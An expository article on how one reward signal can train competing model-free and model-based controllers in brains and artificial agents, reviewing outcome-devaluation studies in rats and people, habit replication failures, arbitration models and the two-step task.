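# Competing controllers trained by one reward signal in brains and artificial agents

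## One reward, several ways of choosing an action

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, can learn to act well from reward. The agent starts in some situation, called a state, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward. The reward is a single number, high when things have gone well and low or negative when they have not. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to find out by trying, even though many rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. The field developed partly in computer science and partly in the psychology of animal learning, and neuroscientists now use its equations to describe how brains learn.

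An agent with only one quantity to accumulate can still have several processes for choosing actions, and these can favour different actions at the same moment. In the standard example, from neuroscience, a process that stores how much reward actions have brought competes with one that works out what each action would lead to now. Whether this competition counts as inner conflict depends on distinctions that everyday talk of "wanting" doesn't make.

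### Reward, value and prediction error

A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or how likely each action is. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from that state if it keeps to its policy. Actions have values in the same sense. Reward and value often differ. The philosopher Haas (2022), in *Reinforcement learning*, gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee.

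Agents have to learn values, and one very common method corrects an earlier guess with a later one. Haas borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Someone who on Monday put the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday puts it at 60%, can lower Monday's figure straight away without waiting for Saturday. In a reinforcement learner the size of the correction depends on the reward prediction error:

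δ = r + γ V(next state) − V(state)

Here δ (delta) is the error and r is the reward the agent has just received. V(state) is the stored value of the state the agent has just left, and V(next state) is the stored value of the state it has reached. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts compared with reward now. The sum r + γ V(next state) is a new estimate of the old state's value, and subtracting the stored value gives δ. The agent then multiplies δ by the learning rate, a fraction, and adds the result to V(state). Neuroscientists have long linked δ to brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons.

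Suppose drinking the coffee gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and every stored value starts at 0. On the first morning, the drink produces an error of 10, and the value of having a full cup in hand rises to 5. On the second morning, going from ground beans to a full cup brings no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of having ground beans rises to 2.25. Over many mornings, value spreads backwards from the reward to the steps that lead to it.

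### A driver and a closed road

An agent that has stored such values can look them up and choose the available action with the highest one, without predicting what any action will lead to. This is model-free control, and the stored numbers are called cached values. Model-based control uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each action and evaluates those outcomes at the time of choosing.

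A driver has taken the same road home from work for years. At one junction, the driver can turn onto the usual road or continue along a longer one. Getting home by the usual road gives a reward of 5, getting home by the longer road gives 3, and getting stuck at a barrier gives 0. To keep the sums simple, γ is 1. Today the driver hears on the radio that roadworks have closed the usual road.

| | Usual turn | Longer road |
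|---|---|---|
| Cached value | 5 | 3 |
| Value from planning today | 0 | 3 |

The planned value changes at once. *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) divides a model for planning into three parts: where each action leads, what outcome occurs there, and how desirable the agent currently finds that outcome. The radio report changes one entry in the first part, the one for where the usual turn leads. The next search through the model reaches the barrier and returns a value of 0.

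The cached value stays at 5. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain why this problem is not specific to one algorithm. A cached value is a sum of expected future rewards, and the agent keeps no record of how much of the 5 depended on the stretch of road that is now shut, so it cannot use the news to correct the total. Only experience can lower it. If the driver takes the turn and meets the barrier, the prediction error is 0 + 0 − 5 = −5, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the cached value drops to 4. A second failed trip lowers it to 3.2 and a third to 2.56, which is below the 3 stored for the longer road. With several junctions between the turn and the barrier, relearning would typically take longer, because the lower value would have to spread back one state at a time.

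However, looking up two numbers takes very little computation. Planning takes much more, because a driver facing ten junctions with two options at each must choose among 1,024 possible routes before the lights change.

Each of these processes is a controller, meaning a process that ranks or selects actions and can drive behaviour by itself. An agent with two controllers also needs arbitration, a way to decide how much influence each has on a given choice. One simple method is a weighted average. If the driver chose this way, with a weight w on planning, the usual turn would score 5 × (1 − w) and the longer road 3. For any w below 0.4, the driver would turn into the closed road, even though planning had some influence on the decision. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a software agent that blends model-free and model-based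 values according to how reliable each has recently been. The agent then adds a bias from Pavlovian control, which consists of built-in responses such as approaching whatever predicts reward. For the brain, Daw, Niv and Dayan propose in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control* that the controller with the less uncertain estimate prevails.

Drummond and Niv mention an everyday mistake similar to the driver's, in which people who have moved house can plan the new way home but take the turn to their old address while chatting to a friend. Most people would call that a habit. Psychologists use the word for a trained response that persists even when its outcome is no longer wanted, and many of them model habits as model-free control. But some newer accounts trace habits to repetition instead, as *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control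 Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes. On those accounts, a person could have a strong habit without a high cached value for the action.

### What two controllers can share

The statement that two controllers "have the same reward" is ambiguous, and a good deal turns on which meaning is intended.

The two controllers share one reward in the sense that the driver's cached value and the driver's plan are both estimates of how much reward will follow from taking the turn. A controller that learned from a different reward would be estimating a different quantity. Daw and colleagues describe the two systems as different methods for "estimating the same underlying quantities".

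Controllers can share a reward without sharing a prediction-error signal. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a design in which model-free learning uses reward prediction errors, while model-based learning uses state prediction errors, which measure the mismatch between the state the agent expected to reach and the state it did reach. One error can be zero while the other is large. Suppose the driver takes the usual turn and meets a diversion that is just as quick. The reward matches the cached value, so δ is 0 and the cached value does not change. But the driver's map was wrong, so the state prediction error is large.

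Two learners could receive identical error signals and still store different values, for instance if one keeps separate values for weekdays and weekends and the other keeps one value for both. But if two controllers read from the same store of values and each picks the highest-valued action, they cannot disagree. Partial sharing is common. Drummond and Niv use chess to show the two systems working together: a player may search a few moves ahead and then judge the resulting position from a stored impression of how good such positions tend to be. An error in that impression affects the plan too, so the two controllers may agree on a bad move.

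An agent with one reward can disagree with itself only if its controllers share that reward but estimate value differently. They may or may not share an error signal.

### Whether one reward allows a conflict

An agent with only one reward can still be in conflict with itself, because it chooses actions using estimates of value and can hold several estimates at once, which may rank the same options differently. A person who wants both to keep a promise and to stay in bed has two conflicting goals. A single reward instead puts every outcome on one scale, so any two options are comparable, but the agent still has to estimate which is better.

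Daw and colleagues propose two controllers that are both rational and pursue the same optimum by different computations. They contrast this proposal with theories of drug abuse and self-control that set a "rational" system against an "emotional" one. If two such controllers can produce real conflict, then conflict does not require a part of the agent that pursues a different goal.

The answer affects whether we can assume that an agent trained by a single reward has a single motive and that everything it does serves that motive. This depends partly on what a motive is, and philosophers disagree about that. Haas describes two theories of desire that have different implications for the driver. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward. The driver then has one such desire, to be home, and the controllers differ only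 in the route they favor. On the theory Haas defends, assigning expected value to something is also a way of desiring it. The driver's two controllers assign different values to the same turn, which begins to look like two opposed desires.

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, compare the behaviour of model-free agents to fast, intuitive human thought. They resist the view that model-free control is only reflex and that a cached value is not a motive. Dayan (2021), in *When will's wont wants wanting*, is noncommittal. He applies the same distinctions to temptation and long-term goals, but calls the conflicts between them "putative".

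Four tests help to separate a conflict from things that merely resemble one.

1. Do the controllers learn from the same reward? If they do not, disagreement is unsurprising, like that of two employees with different bosses. One reward need not mean one need, however. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a fixed formula can combine several drives, such as hunger and thirst, into one number, and that if their relative weight shifts with circumstances, the description of the state can include those circumstances. (The paper itself doubts that a single number is enough for living things, and cites a proof that rewards with several dimensions can express more than a single number can.) In a computer program the reward is there in the code for anyone to read. In an animal nobody hands out points. The brain has to generate rewards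 from what it senses, so a shared reward is something researchers infer.

2. Do they rank the actions differently at the same moment? Different numbers are not enough. If planning gave the usual turn 4 where the cached value was 5, both would still put it above the longer road at 3, and the driver would have nothing to settle. Ordinary behaviour seldom answers this question, since the same action may come from either controller. Experimenters therefore look for situations like the closed road, in which the two must part.

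3. Can each drive behaviour? Two thermometers on a wall may give different readings without any conflict in the room, because neither moves anything. An estimate of value that never affects action is in the same position. In brains the evidence comes largely from injury: Drummond and Niv report that disabling either of the two circuits leaves the other in control. With a program, an engineer can set the weight on one controller to zero and watch what the agent does.

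4. Does the disagreement last? Cached values approach the true expected rewards as experience accumulates, so in a world that stays the same the driver's two controllers should end in agreement. Haas (2018), in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, draws the practical moral. Someone who gets out of bed from habit to brush his teeth, against his own better judgment, should do so only once or twice, because the habitual system learns from the bad result. But more experience does not always help. Suppose the usual road closes at random one day in five, and the radio always announces it. The cached value of the turn will settle near 4, the average of four good days and one bad one, which is still above 3. On every day of closure planning will give the turn 0, and the two controllers will disagree however many years the driver has been making the journey. The disagreement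 would disappear if the driver stored one cached value for the junction on days with an announcement and another for days without. How long it lasts therefore depends on what information each controller uses, as well as on the amount of practice.

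## Rats and people working for food they no longer want

The driver's plan and cached value diverged because roadworks changed where a turn led. Animal researchers more often keep the route the same and change how much the animal wants the outcome. They train a rat to press a lever for food, reduce its desire for that food, and see whether it keeps pressing. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, is the standard way to tell a planned action from a habit. It gives clear results in rats, but in people it has produced one well-known success and a series of failures, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret them.

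### How the test works

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever triggers a well-practised movement regardless of the food. The behaviour looks the same in both cases. In the early 1980s the psychologists Adams and Dickinson devised a test to tell these apart. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes it step by step. First the rat learns, in a test chamber, that pressing the lever brings pellets. Then the experimenters make the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill, usually in its home cage, or by pairing the pellets with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Finally they return the rat to the lever, and this time pressing produces nothing.

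The rat must not press the lever during the second step or receive pellets during the third, because either could let it update the cached value of pressing. Each time the rat pressed, received a pellet and found it disgusting, that value would drop, as the driver's did at the barrier. After several such presses, a purely model-free rat would stop too, and the experiment could not distinguish it from a rat that had planned.

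Withholding the pellets also lowers the cached value, but it lowers the value of every unrewarded action in the same way. Experimenters therefore compare the devalued action with another whose food the rat still wants. If the rat presses less for the unwanted food from the start of the test, it must be using its knowledge that this action leads to that food and that the food is no longer worth having. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed, and many treat it as model-based control.

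A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret than one that stops. It may have a strong habit, or it may just be bad at planning. De Wit and colleagues point out that the test defines habit and goal-directed control as opposites, so researchers cannot tell from one score which of them has changed.

### Overtraining and brain damage in rats

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued food than for one they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for the devalued food. Adams, Dickinson and their colleagues established this pattern in the 1980s, and it is the main reason for thinking that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. It also fits the proposal by Daw, Niv and Dayan that the controller with the more certain estimate controls behavior, because a cached value becomes more reliable with experience.

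Habits depend on the kind of training as well as the amount. They form faster when food becomes available after an interval than when it depends on the number of presses. In an experiment that de Wit and colleagues cite, rats that could choose between two responses during training stayed goal-directed even after extensive practice.

The evidence for two controllers, rather than one that gets out of date, comes from brain damage. Much of it concerns the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives input from many areas of the cortex. Rats with damage to the outer part of its upper region, the dorsolateral striatum, remain goal-directed even after extended training, according to the review *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum makes habits appear early. Disrupting dopamine within the dorsolateral part is enough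 to prevent habits from forming, as *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* notes.

Two areas at the front of the rat's brain form a similar pair. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* describes experiments in which rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex ignored changes in the value of their goal, while rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex became more sensitive to its value. Both effects appeared after both short and long training.

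The injured rats stopped pressing for food they no longer wanted, while equally practised healthy rats kept pressing. It would be odd for an injury to improve performance this way if rats had only one controller, which slowly became less sensitive to the outcome. The natural explanation is that the healthy rats could also have acted on the food's current value, but a second process prevented them.

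### One success with people, and many failures

Tricomi, Balleine and O’Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rat experiment for people in a brain scanner. Hungry volunteers saw an abstract image and a diagram showing which button to press, and pressed as often as they liked. One image was paired with chocolate sweets and another with corn chips. Each second, a reward had a one-in-ten chance of becoming available, and the next press earned it. A picture of the food then appeared, and participants ate the food they had earned afterwards.

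One group had two eight-minute sessions on a single day, and the other had four a day for three days, six times as much practice. Everyone then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant, and went back into the scanner for three minutes of unrewarded pressing. The 16 people trained for one day pressed less for the food they had just eaten. The 15 trained for three days pressed about as much for it as for the other food, although both groups reported a similar loss of appetite for it. Over the three days of training, the response to the images grew in the rear part of the putamen, which researchers take to be the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum.

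For years this was the only experiment in which more practice had made people less sensitive to devaluation. De Wit and colleagues looked for the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and didn't find it in any of them. Two of the experiments copied Tricomi's. In another two, people pressed foot pedals to avoid something unpleasant. The fifth used the slips-of-action task, in which people earn points instead of food.

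| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one wrist from the shock machine |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Slips of action | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal, in the same people | A notice announced that some coins now cost points |
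| Tricomi's task, New York | 64 | 1 day or 3 days | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Tricomi's task, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day or 3 days | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |

In the slips-of-action task, participants learned whether to press left or right for each of four logos, and each logo earned its own kind of coin. After an imaginary stock market crash, a screen showed the coins with two of them crossed out. The logos then appeared in quick succession, for one second each, and participants had to respond only to those whose coins were still good. A response to a logo whose coin had been crossed out counted as a slip.

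People adjusted to the devaluation in all five experiments. Those who could no longer receive a shock on one side reduced their responses on that side by 74% on average, against 2% on the other. More training made no reliable difference in any experiment. The noise experiment came closest to showing one, but people with 96 trials per signal were, if anything, more flexible than those with 48. In New York, the three-day group pressed an average of 8,642 times during training and the one-day group 1,897 times, and both cut back on the unwanted snack. The longer-trained group in Amsterdam agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but their choices were no less flexible than those of the group with less training.

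De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that a null result may only mean the training was too short, and they cite a diary study in which everyday habits took 66 days to form on average. But the original success came from 31 people, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. Two larger attempts followed.

In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) ran Tricomi's task with 306 people in four laboratories. Training length had no significant effect at any site. The obvious remaining difference was that Tricomi had tested people in a scanner, where noise and stress might encourage habits. In *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023) therefore ran the task in a scanner with 123 people, about four times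 as many as Tricomi had tested. Training length again made no difference. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, a fivefold increase in practice within a single session of the avoidance task also made no difference.

### Habits within a day, or food that people still wanted

On average, people in these experiments looked goal-directed, but Pool and colleagues suspected that the average hid differences between people. For each person, they took the change in pressing for the food that kept its value and subtracted the change in pressing for the devalued food. A large positive score means the person responded to devaluation, and a score near zero means the person treated the two foods alike. Using a statistical procedure for detecting hidden groups, they found two, one of 94 people who had adjusted and one of 212 who had adjusted little or not at all. The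 second group included 101 of the 149 people trained for one day and 111 of the 157 trained for three days.

They concluded that the task might create habits so effectively that most people are already habitual after a day, which would leave little for two more days to change. The same kind of analysis of the scanner experiment gave similar results, and Gera and colleagues drew a similar conclusion.

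In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) at the University of Málaga give almost the opposite explanation. They argue that the people who kept pressing were mostly goal-directed and still wanted the food. Participants could save their winnings for later instead of eating them while full. Some may have stopped eating early out of embarrassment, or pressed because there was nothing else to do. The researchers also doubt that a habit could reach full strength in one day. If habits are links between a situation and a response that strengthen with repetition, three days of repetition should produce stronger habits than one, and a good test should detect the difference.

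Another experiment used money instead of snacks to make the devaluation harder to ignore. Participants earned gold bars and diamonds of equal value, then were told that one of the two would now reduce their payment. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. Training length again had no significant effect on how far people adjusted. The grouping procedure still found two groups, although the researchers had predicted one, but this time most people adjusted strongly (71, compared with 36 who adjusted weakly). Weak adjusters were less common after three days of training (12 of 52) than after one (24 of 55), which is hard to reconcile with practice producing habits in this task.

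The Málaga group then looked at how much people still liked the devalued outcome. In their own data, people whose ratings of the two outcomes differed more also changed their pressing more, with a rank correlation of 0.32. They found the same relation when they reanalysed the earlier data, with correlations of 0.20 for Pool's participants and about 0.28 for Gera's. Changes in hunger did not predict pressing in either of these earlier datasets.

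This is good evidence that failed devaluation accounts for some of the apparent habits. It doesn't show that failed devaluation accounts for all of them, since correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained. The new experiment also changed both the kind of reward and the way it lost its value, without a comparison group that ate to fullness. A spoken or written announcement may prompt people to plan. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the experiments that do find habits growing with practice also use instructions.

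Some participants in the weakly adjusting group never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test. They had pressed so little during training that their scores could hardly change. A score near zero is therefore poor evidence that a particular person has a habit.

Pool and colleagues also reported, as an exploratory finding, that longer training did produce habits in people with little anxiety and worry, while more anxious people seemed habitual from the first day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found no such effect. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* reports that patterns of activity in the left posterior putamen during early learning predicted which of 199 people would later ignore devaluation. This supports the idea that people differ from the start, but it does not show whether those who keep pressing do so out of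 habit or because they still want the reward.

In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) reported inducing habits outside the laboratory. Participants had a phone game that they could open whenever they liked to search a planet for gold, which was worth real money. Each visit cost a little gold. On the third day for one group, and the tenth day for two others, a message announced that the player's warehouse was full, so any gold found during the rest of that day was worthless. By the study's statistical model, visits fell to about 12% of the previous day's level after short training, and to 23% and 28% in the two groups with long training.

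This is the effect researchers had been looking for, in a setting closer to ordinary life, but it is fragile. The planned statistical model did not fit the data, so the team had to choose another. Their prespecified score for individual flexibility was almost the same after short training (0.47) as after long training (0.45). Even the players with long training gave up most of their visits.

### When people must answer quickly

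All versions of Tricomi's task let people press at their own pace, so someone who feels an urge to press for the unwanted food has time to decide against it. If planning can overrule a habit given a few seconds, a self-paced test will miss real habits.

Forced-response experiments control how long people have to prepare a response. The experimenter fixes when an answer is due and varies how long beforehand the signal appears, so people sometimes have to respond before they are ready. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe one such experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, in which participants learned which response went with each of four signals. Some practised in one session and others over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the signals. People with more practice were more likely to give the old response when they had little time, but this effect disappeared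 when they had longer.

Other experiments have found the same pattern with different measures. Martínez-López and colleagues reported that people with more practice needed more time to produce the new response correctly. Luque and colleagues found that people were slower to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value, and this delay grew with training, but only under time pressure. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes people switching between two sets of learned responses. Those with extensive practice favoured the more practised set when they answered after roughly half a second to a second, but this bias had largely gone at two and a half to three seconds.

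The effect of extra time helps resolve the ambiguity in the devaluation test. If long practice had simply made people worse at planning, extra time should not have restored their performance so completely. They evidently knew the new rule and could follow it, but an older response was ready first.

Speed cannot be the whole explanation, because two of de Wit's tests were also fast. The slips-of-action logos stayed on screen for one second. At the end of the Amsterdam experiment, people saw each image for 0.8 seconds and had to respond only for the snack they preferred. Out of 27 chances for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the preferred one and fewer than 3 for the other, and training had no effect. This may be because these tasks required people to withhold a response, whereas Hardwick's required a different movement. Du and Haith have found that choosing and preparing a response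 becomes habitual more readily than starting it. A person might therefore have a strong habit about which key to press and still find it easy not to press any key.

Forced-response experiments give the clearest evidence of habits in people, but they measure a link between a signal and a movement. They do not show that the old response retains a high cached value. People might make that response first only because they have made it so often.

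### Is the conflict only between past and present reward?

One objection is that outcome devaluation may not reveal a conflict inside the rat, because the cached value and the plan describe different times. The cached value correctly summarises how rewarding pressing was when the rat was hungry, while the plan correctly predicts how rewarding it would be now that the rat is full or associates pellets with nausea.

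One answer to this objection is that the cached value, if it drives the habit, still makes the rat press the lever even though it is out of date. Two estimates can describe different periods and yet favour different actions now. The objection is right, however, that an outdated value does not by itself require two controllers, because an agent with only cached values would also keep pressing. The lesion experiments are needed to show that another process in the same kind of animal would have led it to stop.

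Devaluation can also be described without saying that the reward has changed. If the reward follows a fixed formula that takes hunger into account, eating until full changes only the rat's state. The rat has never pressed the lever while full, so it carries over a value that it learned while hungry. In the case of nausea, illness was always bad, and the rat has now learned that pellets lead to it. Under both descriptions, the two controllers estimate the same quantity, and one has failed to use new information. But almost any change of taste could be described this way, so these descriptions show only that the rats' reward could be constant.

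An experiment would be more convincing if it left the outcome's value unchanged. Contingency degradation does this by changing the connection between action and reward instead, so that withholding the response brings more reward than making it. How well rats adapt to this change seems to depend on how much training they have had, though results differ between studies.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried it with people in three experiments, reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. In the first, 50 students learned that responding during a given second earned coins 60% of the time and that doing nothing earned none. They practised with one shape on the screen for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for 6. In the test, responding still earned coins 60% of the time, but doing nothing now earned them 90% of the time. Students cut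 their responding from about nine seconds out of ten to fewer than four, equally for both shapes. The other two experiments found no effect of extra practice either.

So this test cannot answer the objection for people. It also doesn't show that they have no habits, because coins kept arriving during the test. A model-free learner could have discovered within the two minutes that waiting paid better. The rat experiments prevent this by giving no rewards during the test.

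Hardwick's experiment provides a better answer. It changed which response was correct, but a correct response was as desirable as before. Practised people still gave the old response when hurried, so their disagreement cannot be one between a past and a present reward. The uncertainty already mentioned remains, because the old response may come first through repetition alone, in which case it would not be an estimate of reward. For people, the experiments that best establish a disagreement provide the least evidence about whether both sides learned from reward.

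### The four tests applied

In rats, the same pellets train both the habit and the plan, so it is reasonable to infer that the two share a reward. This inference depends on treating hunger as part of the rat's situation and on assuming that habits are learned values. If habits come from repetition alone, reward affects them only by keeping the rat pressing the lever during training.

Comparisons between animals suggest that the two controllers favour different actions at the same moment. After equal practice, a healthy rat presses for food it doesn't want, while a rat without a working dorsolateral striatum refrains. In people, the evidence can come from one individual, who gives the old response after half a second and the new one after three seconds. Tricomi's task doesn't provide such evidence, because the people who keep pressing may want the snack.

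Rats most clearly pass the test of whether each controller can drive behaviour. After damage to one controller, a rat still responds to the current value of its food, while after damage to the other, it ignores that value. Time pressure separates the two controllers in uninjured people, but less clearly, because a hurried person may also be guessing.

We can learn very little from the devaluation test about how long the disagreement would last, because the test runs for only a few minutes and withholds the food so that the habit cannot learn. If the rat could taste the pellets it earned, the two controllers would come to agree. They could keep disagreeing because of changes in hunger, as they did for the driver because of occasional road closures, if a rat pressed both when hungry and when full but stored a single value for both conditions. The rats in these experiments were always hungry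 while learning to press, so the experiments don't show whether real animals store values this crudely. In people who must answer quickly, each disagreement ends within about three seconds but can return with the next signal.

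## Planned and remembered values in the two-step choice task

When a rat's plan and its cached value disagree, its brain has to choose between them, perhaps by comparing how certain they are. Researchers have studied this competition in people mainly with the two-step task. The planning and cached-value controllers disagree in this task about which first choice a win should raise in value. Because a coin is worth the same throughout, their disagreement can't come from a change in how much the person wants it.

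### Acting on the more certain estimate

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) starts from the fact that no brain could make perfect use of its experience, because it would have to plan in every version of the world that fits what the animal has seen. Model-based and model-free control are two approximations that introduce different errors.

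Planning uses new information immediately, so it makes good use of limited experience. But a long search has to skip some branches, and each further step adds error. Looking up a cached value adds almost no error of this kind, but new information reaches cached values only one step at a time.

In the model, each controller keeps a probability distribution for each action over the chance that the action will eventually bring food. The mean of the distribution is the controller's estimate, and the variance is its uncertainty. For each action, the agent uses the estimate with the smaller variance. If the planned estimate of the chance of food after a press is 0.3 with a variance of 0.01, and the cached estimate is 0.8 with a variance of 0.02, the agent uses 0.3, even though 0.8 is higher. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the chance of food, not risk, so a rat that knows that exactly half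 of its presses bring food is certain of the value of a press, even though it can't predict whether the next one will bring food.

Daw, Niv and Dayan simulated a rat whose two controllers, planning and caching, began equally uncertain. Early in training, planning was always more certain. Neither controller became completely certain, because the model assumes that the world may change and gives old observations less and less weight. After long training, planning became less certain than caching about pressing the lever. The lever is two steps from the food, since the rat must then go to the tray, and the extra step of search added uncertainty to planning. Planning remained more certain about going to the tray, which is one step from the food. It also remained more certain about the lever when the simulated rat could earn two foods by two different actions, because this spread the rat's experience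 over more situations, and scarce data affect cached values more than planned ones.

These results match the finding that overtrained rats ignored devaluation unless they had two responses to choose between. The evidence about the tray is weaker because, in the experiment that the model reproduces, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

The model was built to explain known results, so a new prediction would test it better. In some experiments, rats keep working for a devalued food until they have tasted it in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed system learns from the taste that the food is now bad. On the uncertainty account, the taste makes the planned value more certain, so it overrides the cached one. If Daw, Niv and Dayan are right, rats with a disabled caching system should stop working for the food without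 tasting it first.

The rule selects the controller that should usually be more accurate, but this may be the wrong one when something changes. For example, devaluing the food makes the cached value of pressing outdated without making it less certain.

### Judging reliability from recent errors

Keeping and comparing whole probability distributions takes a lot of computation, possibly as much as using cached values saves. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, propose that the brain judges each controller by how reliable its predictions are. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, explain how this can be done with little computation. The arbitrator tracks each controller's recent errors. Large reward prediction errors lower the estimated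 reliability of model-free control, and large state prediction errors lower that of model-based control. If a driver's usual streets kept leading somewhere unexpected, state prediction errors would build up and cached values would gain influence. This model also blends the two sets of values, whereas the 2005 model picked one estimate for each action.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty used brain scans to look for such an arbitrator. Activity in two areas at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked both reliabilities and the comparison between them. When the model assigned more control to planning, these areas were less strongly connected with areas that represent model-free values. They suggest that arbitration may work by holding back the model-free system. The scans fit this idea, but the findings are correlational and do not show that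 these areas carry out the arbitration.

Kim and colleagues then varied two features of a similar task with 24 adults. They made the results of an action either fairly predictable (90% against 10%) or completely unpredictable (50% against 50%), and they offered either two or four options at the second step. People tended to plan more when there were more options, although the researchers had expected extra options to overwhelm planning. They fell back on model-free control only when the task was both complex and unpredictable. Reliability is therefore unlikely to be the only factor, and the effort planning takes and its likely benefit may matter too. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports that people adjust their planning to the demands of their environment.

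### One trial, calculated both ways

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, introduced the two-step task to measure both controllers in the same person. Each trial begins with a choice between two options, A and B. Option A leads to one screen (blue) on 70% of trials and to another (pink) on the other 30%. Option B reverses these percentages. Each of these screens offers its own two options, and the chosen one may pay a coin. The chance of a coin from each of the four options drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants always have something to learn.

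Suppose a coin counts as 1 and no coin as 0, every stored value is 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. The model's parameter λ (lambda) sets how much of the final reward prediction error passes straight back to the first choice. Here λ is 1, so the whole error passes back. A person chooses A, reaches the pink screen by a rare transition, picks an option there and wins a coin.

The coin is 0.5 more than the stored value predicted. Adding half of this error raises the cached value of A to 0.75, and B stays at 0.5. The option that the person picked on the pink screen also rises to 0.75. Planning combines the best option on each screen with the chance of getting there:

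A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675

A coin on the pink screen is stronger evidence for choosing B than for choosing A, because B usually leads to pink. If the coin had come on the blue screen instead, the two controllers would have favored the same choice.

| After choosing A and winning | Cached A | Cached B | Planned A | Planned B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare transition, to pink | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.675 |
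| Usual transition, to blue | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.575 |

If the person blends the two sets of values after the rare transition, with a weight w on planning, A scores 0.75 − 0.175w and B scores 0.5 + 0.175w. B therefore scores higher only if w exceeds about 0.71. The weight must be this large because B's planned value is only 0.1 higher than A's, while A's cached value is 0.25 higher than B's.

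### Mixed choices and a mixed brain signal

Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave the task to 17 people in a brain scanner, for 201 trials each. They told participants that each first option led mainly to one of the two screens, but not which one. After a win, someone who relied only on cached values would tend to repeat their first choice, whichever transition had occurred. Someone who only planned would repeat it if the transition was the usual one and tend to switch if it was rare.

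On average, people used both planned and remembered values. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, and this effect was stronger after usual transitions than after rare ones. The effect of winning was reliable in 14 of the 17 people, the difference between transitions was reliable in 10, and 7 people showed both. The median weight on planning was 0.39, and half of the participants had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reports a higher weight, with a mean of 0.63, for people with alcohol use disorder.

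All these weights are below the threshold of 0.71, but that threshold depends on λ, which had a median of 0.57 in the 2011 experiment. With λ at 0.57, the coin would raise the cached value of A only to about 0.64, and anyone with a weight above about 0.59 would lean towards B. A person with a weight of 0.39 would still lean towards A, and a person with a weight of 0.63 towards B.

In the scans, prediction errors calculated partly from planned values explained activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, better than purely model-free errors did. The contribution of planning was larger in people whose choices showed more planning. This was surprising because neuroscientists had generally taken activity there to reflect model-free prediction errors, which should not depend on whether a transition was usual or rare, even in someone who plans.

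This is puzzling, because a planner learns where actions lead and what reward is there without needing errors in long-run value. Daw, Gershman and colleagues suggest that planned values may help to train the model-free controller. In their proposal, a critic that evaluates situations by planning could train an actor, the part that selects actions. The actor could then select the actions that planning favored without planning again. Two controllers connected in this way would disagree less often than two that learned separately.

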